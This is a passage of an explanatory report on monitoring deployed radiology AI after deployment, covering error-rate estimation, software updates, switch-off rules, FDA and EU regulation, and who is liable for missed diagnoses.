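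This result is promising but rests on only two new hospitals. The researchers drew 20 batches of images from each, but batches from the same hospital are not independent tests. Half of the images showed tumours, whereas almost all images in screening are normal, so average confidence there could stay high while the model missed more disease. A model that relies on a shortcut can also give wrong answers with high confidence. Many commercial products give only a yes or no, without a confidence score to monitor.

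The flag rate, or the share of scans that the software flags, is even easier to monitor. It revealed the problem in London within two weeks, but it is much better at detecting extra false alarms than missed disease. Suppose a hospital scans 200 heads a week, 5% of them with a bleed, and its software starts with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The formula above, applied to the flag rate, gives:

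| What changes | Flag rate before | Flag rate after | Scans needed to detect it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity falls to 90% | 9.5% | 14.25% | about 270 | 9–10 days |
| Sensitivity falls to 85% | 9.5% | 9.0% | about 21,000 | 2 years |

Missed bleeds barely affect the flag rate because few scans show a bleed. If the software began missing more bleeds while the share of patients with bleeds rose from 5% to 5.6%, the flag rate could stay the same. A steady flag rate is therefore weak evidence that the software is still finding disease.

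### Using radiologists' reports as the answer

For most scans, the radiologist's report is the closest thing a hospital has to a diagnosis. Hospitals can monitor the software by having a language model read these reports and comparing its answers with the software's, as the Emory researchers did.

*Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to check a detection tool's results against the radiology reports for 332,809 head CTs from 37 American practices. In a sample of 200 scans that radiologists then reviewed, GPT-4 Turbo was always right when it recorded a bleed and right 98.8% of the time when it recorded none. The study also found that the odds of a false flag from the detection tool were about seven times as high on Philips scanners, a local weakness that a practice could act on.

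Flanders and colleagues report that the researchers drew the 200 scans from those the software had flagged, so the review could not measure how many bleeds the software had missed. The radiologists' original reports had missed 6.4% of the bleeds that the review confirmed. Monitoring that relied on those reports would have counted the software's correct flags on those missed bleeds as errors.

Flanders and colleagues had less success with the language models. They used nine models to classify the reports and reviewed 1,726 reports by hand, mostly those where the models' vote disagreed with the bleed detector. Of these, 14% were too vague or incomplete to classify, for example because the radiologist had written only that nothing had changed. On the rest, one of the two best models recognised 85% of the bleeds, with a specificity of 72%. The models often misclassified swelling or blood on the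 scalp as bleeding inside the skull, because the instructions did not explain the difference. These reports were unusually difficult, so the models were probably more accurate on ordinary ones. But a hospital most needs accurate classification when the models and the detector disagree, because those cases are the apparent errors.

Another problem is that the radiologists had seen the AI's answer before writing their reports. Suppose 100 patients have a bleed and the software misses 15. If the radiologists find 10 of those but overlook the other 5, their reports will list 95 bleeds. The software found 85 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 89% instead of 85%, and this overestimate grows as radiologists defer to the software more often.

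Other AI models can check a system without relying on the radiology report. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five models to detect bleeds and compared their answers with those of an FDA-cleared product on 2,919 scans. When all five agreed with the product, a radiologist could be more confident in its answer. But all five also agreed with 138 of the product's 592 errors, almost a quarter, usually because the bleed was very faint or something else closely resembled one. Fang and colleagues also found that double-checking the product's negative answers was not worthwhile where only 5% of scans showed a bleed, because the false alarms outweighed the gain in accuracy.

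### Combining a few expert labels with many predicted ones

A hospital can use experts to correct the language model's mistakes instead of relying on either alone. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, developed a method that, in its simplest form, estimates the software's error rate as:

Error rate = predicted rate on all scans + (expert rate on the sample − predicted rate on the sample)

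Suppose a language model reads the reports of 10,000 scans and labels the software as wrong on 6% of them. Experts check a random 200 of these scans and find that the software was wrong on 4%, but the language model had labeled it as wrong on 7% of the same 200. The error rate from the labels is three percentage points too high in this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 scans is 6% − 3% = 3%.

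The estimate is right on average even if the language model is poor, but a good model makes it more precise. If the software's error rate is 4% and the language model and experts disagree about 1% of scans, 200 expert checks combined with the language model's 10,000 predictions give an estimate about as precise as 700 expert checks alone.

The method also limits false alarms from repeated testing. It calculates a lower limit for the average error rate since monitoring began, and raises an alarm only when that limit exceeds the highest plausible starting rate by more than an agreed margin. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a level the hospital chooses, however often it checks.

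However, averaging over the whole period makes the method slow to detect a late decline. If the error rate is 5% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 15%, the average will take another 50 weeks to reach 10%. A hospital could restart the average at intervals, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. Sensitivity is also harder to monitor this way than the overall error rate, because a random 200 head CTs might include only ten bleeds. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on image classification, language models and telecommunications, so its value in a working radiology department is unknown.

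### When the software itself changes

A software update can suddenly change a system's accuracy, even if the patients and scanners stay the same. In *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026) ran two prototype versions of a Siemens bleed detector on the same 996 head CTs, 103 of which showed a bleed.

| | Earlier version | Later version |
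|---|---|---|
| Bleeds found | 80 (77.7%) | 91 (88.3%) |
| False alarms | 22 | 44 |
| All flags | 102 | 135 |
| Share of all scans classified correctly | 95.5% | 94.4% |

Most hospitals would probably welcome this update because it finds 11 more bleeds, even though it also raises 22 more false alarms. But a hospital that monitored only the share of scans classified correctly would have recorded a decline. Staff would also need to know that the share of flags that are correct fell from 78% to 67%.

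An update that improves average performance can still make some results worse. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara, the product used in the MASAI trial, on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. Among cancers detected at screening, the newer version moved 58 into the highest risk score and 11 out of it. Among the 200 interval cancers, it moved 23 in and 24 out. It also gave the highest score to 963 of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, up from 774 with the older version.

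A hospital can detect such changes before they affect patients by running the old and new versions of the software on the same stored scans, so that differences between patients cannot explain the result. The hospital may then need to reset the threshold, and it must restart monitoring from a new baseline because the old flag rate no longer applies. It can only prepare this way if it knows an update is coming. In its guidance, the American College of Radiology (ACR) asks makers to notify customers before they release a new version and asks hospitals to retrain users afterwards. The next section covers update plans that the FDA has approved in advance for some makers.

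### Pooling results between hospitals

Hospitals that pool their results can detect a fault they all share much sooner. Ten hospitals that each see ten bleeds a week would collect 44 confirmed cases in about three days, while one hospital alone would need four to five weeks. They can also tell whether a problem is local. An update is the likely cause if the flag rate jumps everywhere on the same day, but when only one hospital sees a jump, its staff should check its scanners and patients.

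The ACR runs a registry for this purpose called Assess-AI. Hospitals send it the software's results, details of the scans, and radiology reports with the patients' identities removed. Language models extract the findings from the reports, and the registry measures how often the software's results match those findings. Each hospital can then compare its results with a national benchmark and investigate the disagreements. The ACR lists a dozen supported uses, including detecting brain bleeds, lung clots and blocked brain arteries, but not retinopathy screening or detecting cancer on mammograms.

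Since the registry compares software with radiologists' reports, it measures agreement instead of accuracy, and pooling data does not remove errors in the reports. If radiologists everywhere overlook the same small bleeds as the software, the national benchmark will also be too high. Participation was low at first, and Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully connected and dozens more were joining. In July 2026, ACR said it was working on adding software that drafts whole reports. These drafts will be harder to check because they can be wrong in many more ways than a yes-or-no answer.

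### Deciding when to switch off

Monitoring protects patients only if someone acts on the results. The ACR's guidance, which its council approved in May 2026, recommends that hospitals set rules in advance for when to stop using a product and decide who has the authority to take it offline. Otherwise, staff may spend weeks debating whether a bad month was due to chance. In PACS-AI, the hospital retests a model in silent mode if it breaches a limit, for instance because its accuracy differs too much between patient groups, and returns to an earlier version if the problem remains.

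Vara's mammography software has a safety system called ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring), which automatically returns a site to full reading by radiologists if the signals it tracks move outside set limits. According to Vara, ATMON tracks each site's operating point (the threshold in use and the errors that result), changes in mammography equipment, the health of the computer system, daily performance signals, how many women the site recalls and how many cancers it detects. MedTech Dive reports that customers can also use ATMON without adopting autonomous triage.

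An automatic return to human reading is a sensible safeguard because it does not depend on someone noticing a problem and being willing to act. But Vara's account does not include the limits or how often sites have crossed them, so outsiders cannot judge how quickly ATMON would respond.

Monitoring could pick up a new machine or a jump in the recall rate within days, but it would take far longer to detect missed cancers. Suppose a site normally detects 6 cancers per 1,000 women, and the software starts to clear one in ten of them as normal, so the rate falls to 5.4. Detecting this fall with the same test as before would take about 99,000 mammograms, or almost four years at a site that screens 500 women a week. Vara's software handles more than 250,000 screenings a month in Germany, so the company could detect the same fall in under two weeks if it happened at every site, but not if it happened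 at only one.

Radiologists could check the cleared mammograms directly by reading a random sample, but this would also be slow. At the rate in PRAIM's control group, they would find only about one cancer in every 4,300 mammograms they read.

A site that returns to human reading also needs enough readers. When a hospital switches off software that only prioritizes scans, its radiologists go back to reading them in the usual order. But a screening site that has used autonomous triage to the full extent of Vara's certificate would have to increase its readings from about 430 to 2,000 per 1,000 women. If it had cut staff to match the smaller workload, women would wait longer for their results, and the site would be under pressure to switch the software back on before anyone had found the fault. A site that adopts autonomous triage therefore needs to keep spare reading capacity or arrange for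 radiologists elsewhere to take over.

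## Approval, legal duties and responsibility for errors

Hospitals monitor software that a regulator has allowed onto the market. How much they still have to find out depends on the evidence the regulator required. If the software contributes to a missed diagnosis, the clinician, the hospital and the manufacturer may each be responsible.

### How imaging AI reaches the American market

US law divides medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. Class II devices must meet special controls, which are requirements specific to a type of device, such as a performance standard. The common radiology products for detection, diagnosis and triage are in class II, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

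Makers of class II devices usually apply for clearance under a section of the law known as 510(k). They must show that the new product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. This means the new product has the same purpose and any difference in technology raises no new safety questions. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025, according to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

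A maker whose product has no such predecessor can use the De Novo route. The FDA weighs the product's benefits against its risks and, if satisfied, creates a new device type with its own special controls. IDx-DR took this route in 2018 (Hanhart, Celi and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*). Makers of similar products can then apply under 510(k) by comparing theirs with the first one. The AEYE-DS studies closely followed the design of the IDx-DR trial, so a demanding first trial can raise the standard for later ones.

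Comparing each new product with its predecessor can also lower the standard over time. If reviewers accept a sensitivity up to two percentage points lower each time, it could fall from 95% to 85% after five generations. Special controls prevent this only if they set a fixed minimum.

The evidence regulators look for depends on the product's task. AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to reclassify CAD software to class II* reports that, for detection aids, the FDA has said makers can reduce the risk from false results by showing in reader studies that readers do better with the software. Regulators often expect every reader in such a study to read every case both with and without the software, according to RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*. For triage software, the rule printed in the Federal Register's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) assumes that the usual reading "remains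 the default option for all cases". Since a radiologist will read every scan anyway, the software's own accuracy matters most.

Makers generally do not have to show that their product improves patients' recovery or that it will be equally accurate in every hospital that buys it. The bleed detector at Emory, for instance, was 12 percentage points less sensitive there than in its clearance data.

### Updates agreed in advance

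An update that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new clearance. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker tells the FDA in advance what it intends to change, how it will test each change and what result counts as a pass. If the FDA agrees, the maker can release those updates without another submission.

The FDA therefore reviews the test but not each new version's results before hospitals use that version, so the pass mark matters. An update like the newer version of Transpara would pass a test that counted only how many cancers received the highest score. That version gave the highest score to more cancers overall, but it lowered the score of some that the older version had ranked highest.

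The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) objects that these plans are voluntary and that makers use them inconsistently. It wants the FDA to make them mandatory. It also wants makers to publish a full version history and keep old versions available, so that hospitals can trace a change in results to an update.

### Harrison.ai's petition to skip the review

In October 2025, the radiology AI company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt experienced makers from 510(k) review. A maker with one cleared triage product could have sold new triage products without this review. One clearance for a detection aid, a diagnosis aid or a product combining the two would have exempted a maker's new products of all three types. Makers would still have had to meet the existing special controls, monitor their products after sale and supply them only to sites that trained their users.

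The US health department had already asked for comments on exempting similar products in January 2021, according to the American College of Radiology (2021), but makers still needed clearance in 2025. This time the law set a deadline, and the petition would have succeeded automatically if the FDA had not answered within 180 days.

Radiologists in Sydney or London can use software that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings, but American radiologists cannot, according to Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*. The company says about 1% of American diagnostic radiology tasks use AI. It argues that the delay in access harms patients, especially in rural areas, where an X-ray taken at night may wait a long time before anyone reads it.

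The company's complaint about reader studies is partly justified. Measuring sensitivity for one disease takes roughly 140 positive cases, so 100 findings could require up to 14,000, though fewer if many X-rays showed several findings. Each reader would have to read them all twice. The company's figure for the shortage of radiologists, up to 42,000 by 2033, is less convincing because it is about as many people as the American College of Radiology has members, and those include radiation oncologists and physicists.

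In its comments, the American College of Radiology (2026) neither endorsed the petition nor asked the FDA to reject it. It listed ten recommendations in case the FDA granted it, including:

- Only clinicians who can read the images without AI should be the main users, and the FDA should define what their training has to cover.
- Makers should publish each product's accuracy and limits, because an exempt product would have no public 510(k) summary.
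- Makers and the hospitals that use their products should take part in an independent national registry.
- A maker's earlier clearance should be for the same type of device, comparable technology and a similar kind of image. A clearance for chest X-rays would not count towards software for chest CT.
- The FDA should audit makers' monitoring, open a new channel for reporting failures and be ready to withdraw the exemption quickly.

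The American College of Radiology stood to gain from that condition because it runs Assess-AI, which it gives as an example of a suitable registry. The condition is still sensible, since few hospitals see enough cases to detect a fault on their own. The college also warned that the exemption would shift the work of checking products to hospitals, which receive no dedicated payment for it, and small practices would have to trust the makers.

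It is harder to defend the college's suggestion that the FDA could rely on the software's stand-alone accuracy, instead of reader studies, if all users were qualified. Harrison.ai also supports using stand-alone accuracy as the main evidence. But the radiologists in the American chest X-ray experiment were all qualified, and their average accuracy did not improve when they saw the predictions of an AI that was more accurate than most of them. A maker would need a reader study to find this out.

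### Why the FDA refused

The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. Carey reports that most of the more than 45 public comments had opposed it. The agency argued that a clearance shows only that the cleared product met the standard. A new product may need different expertise, different data and a different reference standard. Finding a lesion is also a different task from scoring how suspicious it is, so experience with one does not prove competence in the other. The petition would have let makers design their own monitoring plans, which the FDA would have had no means of assessing.

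The agency backed this with its own records, which showed that over several years it had put every submission for one type of detection or diagnosis product on hold, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of these submissions came from makers that already had an authorised product of this kind.

Harrison.ai sees this as a sign that the standard itself should be reconsidered. The figure doesn't show whether the company is right, because the holds may have led makers to fix real weaknesses or only to file more paperwork for unchanged products. The FDA could help settle the question by publishing what changed between submission and clearance.

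The most important disagreement was about whether radiologists would notice a failure. When deciding on an exemption, the FDA considers, among other factors, whether users can readily detect harmful changes in a device before they cause injury. The petition claimed that radiologists could do so by looking at the images or through routine testing. The FDA rejected this because a patient's true diagnosis may become known only after the software has contributed to a mistake. In breast screening, a radiologist often cannot tell a correct flag from a false one without a biopsy.

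A rough calculation supports the FDA's position. Suppose a radiologist reads five scans with a bleed each week, and the software's sensitivity falls from 95% to 85%. Over four weeks, the software will miss about three of the 20 bleeds instead of one. But even if its sensitivity had stayed at 95%, it would miss three or more about 8% of the time. The radiologist also has to find those bleeds unaided to know that the software missed them. RSNA made a similar point when it told the FDA that failures in radiology AI "may be silent".

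### Breakthrough designation is not clearance

Several companies want to sell software that drafts whole radiology reports, and some have announced that their product has received breakthrough designation from the FDA. The FDA gives this status to devices that might improve the diagnosis or treatment of serious conditions. The maker gets more contact with reviewers and priority review, but still needs clearance or approval before selling the product.

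Aidoc received the FDA's breakthrough device designation in June 2026 for software that drafts chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings, according to *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026). Harrison.ai announced in November that its drafting software had also received the designation. According to the company's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the product "has not been cleared or approved" and only 16% of breakthrough devices have received authorisation. Some of the rest may still be in development, but a hospital should not treat the designation as evidence that a product works.

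The FDA has not settled how to test medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper asking for views on how to assess the devices' risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

### European device rules and the AI Act

In the European Union, imaging software needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Makers of software that informs a diagnosis generally cannot certify it themselves, so a notified body reviews their quality system, technical file and clinical evidence. Makers must also keep collecting evidence after the software goes on sale.

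The public sees less of an EU review than of an American one. The FDA's 510(k) summaries are the main public source on a cleared product's performance and limits, whereas EU law requires a comparable summary only for implants and devices in the highest risk class. For example, outsiders still cannot check the evidence behind Vara's certificate for unread mammograms.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. The European Union postponed many of these duties in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

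| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI | Makers and hospitals | Already applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Design the system so that people can oversee it | Makers | 2 August 2028 |
| Give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it | Hospitals | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitor the system in use and report serious problems to the maker | Hospitals | 2 August 2028 |

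Makers and hospitals originally had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, as far as possible. They now only have to take measures that support its development, and the law explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level. A hospital could probably comply with a short course that never tests whether radiologists can resist a wrong answer from the AI.

The duties that take effect in 2028 may also change. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must decide where device law already gives equal protection, and it can then limit the overlapping duties in the AI Act. It can limit makers' duty to design for oversight this way, but not hospitals' duty to provide it.

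Older products get a further exemption. A maker that puts a model on the market before August 2028 can keep selling new copies under the old rules as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives makers a reason to delay a major update, even one that would help the model detect more disease. Hospitals buying software in 2029 will need to ask which rules cover it.

Makers also lack most of the technical standards that set out how to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament has since updated.

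### Human oversight when nobody reads the image

The AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, the Act also requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It does not require a person to check every result from a medical imaging system.

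An autonomous reading can therefore be lawful, but staff have to oversee the software in another way. They can decide which patients it may clear, monitor its results across many patients and switch it off. They can also reverse an individual result if they have other information, for instance by having a radiologist assess every woman who reports a symptom, whatever the software's score.

This kind of oversight protects future patients better than current ones. If the software wrongly clears a mammogram and the woman has no symptoms, nobody has a reason to look again. Monitoring may eventually show that the software misses too many cancers, but by then her cancer may have grown. A programme that promises "human oversight" should explain this to patients, because many will assume that a person has looked at their image.

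A radiographer or nurse may be the only person present when the result arrives, but usually cannot judge the image. The hospital needs to assign oversight to someone who can, and give that person the authority to stop the system even if the waiting list grows.

### Who is responsible for a wrong result

A radiologist may clear a head CT after the software has missed a bleed. The lack of an alert is a weak defence if a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed, because the maker sold the product as an aid on the basis that a clinician would still read the scan. But the lack of an alert can also make a radiologist search less carefully, so the clinician may bear the blame for an error that the product helped to cause.

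Hanhart and colleagues report that most AI vendors disclaim liability in their contracts, which shifts it towards physicians. They describe clinicians as "liability sinks", held accountable for decisions over which they have limited control. Hospitals and developers, meanwhile, receive most of the financial gains. Such a contract does not necessarily stop a patient from suing the maker, since the patient never signed it. In the EU, a new product liability directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. A patient harmed by defective software can claim against its maker without proving negligence, but must still prove that the software was defective and caused the harm.

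Suppose the software flags the bleed and the radiologist dismisses the flag. The hospital's records may show what the software marked and when, and a patient's lawyer could present this as a warning that the radiologist ignored. The legal question should be whether dismissing the flag was reasonable at the time. At the Danish hospital with the older detector, almost four in five flags were wrong, so dismissing one was usually correct. A court that hears only about the missed bleed may not realize this, so hospitals have good reason to record the software's local error rates, and radiologists have good reason to record why they dismissed a flag.

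Fear of being sued could also change how radiologists work. They may find it safest to act on every flag from the software, because an unnecessary follow-up scan is less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed bleed. Patients would then have more scans and false alarms, and the hospital would lose much of the benefit of having a radiologist check the software.

The maker of IDx-DR, by contrast, accepts contractual liability for the system's diagnostic errors, an arrangement that Hanhart and colleagues call "innovative but exceptional". The arrangement makes sense for an autonomous test because the family doctor who orders it cannot be expected to find retinopathy that the software missed. It also gives the maker a financial reason to monitor accuracy.

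It is not obvious what counts as an error. Even if the system performs as well as it did in its main trial, it will miss about one in eight patients with more than mild retinopathy. If the maker pays for all harm from these misses, it has to build that cost into the price, much like insurance. If it pays only when the software performs worse than its label, most patients with a missed diagnosis may have no claim against anyone.

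A promise about diagnostic errors also may not cover the rest of the service. The clinic is responsible for using the system on suitable patients and acting on a positive result. At the endocrinology clinic that tested AEYE-DS, more than half of the flagged patients did not complete an examination at the hospital's retina clinic, and any resulting loss of sight would not have been caused by the software's reading.

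### What incident reports and recalls miss

The FDA collects reports of device problems in a public database called MAUDE. The American College of Radiology considers the database inadequate for radiology AI because it relies on people to report problems. A radiologist who disagrees with the software usually writes the correct finding in the radiology report and moves on, because filing an incident report takes time and one disagreement rarely seems serious enough.

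At Emory, the roughly 580 bleeds that the detector appeared to miss in a year were identified from radiologists' reports, so a radiologist had recorded every real one. From the hospital's point of view, the safeguard had worked and there was no incident. The same misses would be far more dangerous in a hospital whose radiologists relied more on the software, but that hospital would find no warning of them in MAUDE.

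A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety. Harrison.ai says it has processed more than 16 million studies with no reported serious incidents or field safety corrective actions (the European term for recalls and similar measures). This is reassuring about obvious faults, such as attaching a result to the wrong patient. But any detection software will miss some disease in that many studies, even when no serious incidents are reported.

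Recalls can also miss a gradual loss of accuracy at one hospital. A maker can recall software when it finds a specific fault and knows which versions have it. But accuracy may fall without such a fault, since the software may be working as designed on patients or scanners it was not designed for.

RSNA wants hospitals as well as makers to report changes in performance directly to the FDA. This should bring in more reports, but the FDA would also need to know how many scans the software had read and how many patients had the disease. Ten missed bleeds would be a serious failure if only 20 patients had bleeds, but a better result than most products achieve if 1,000 did.
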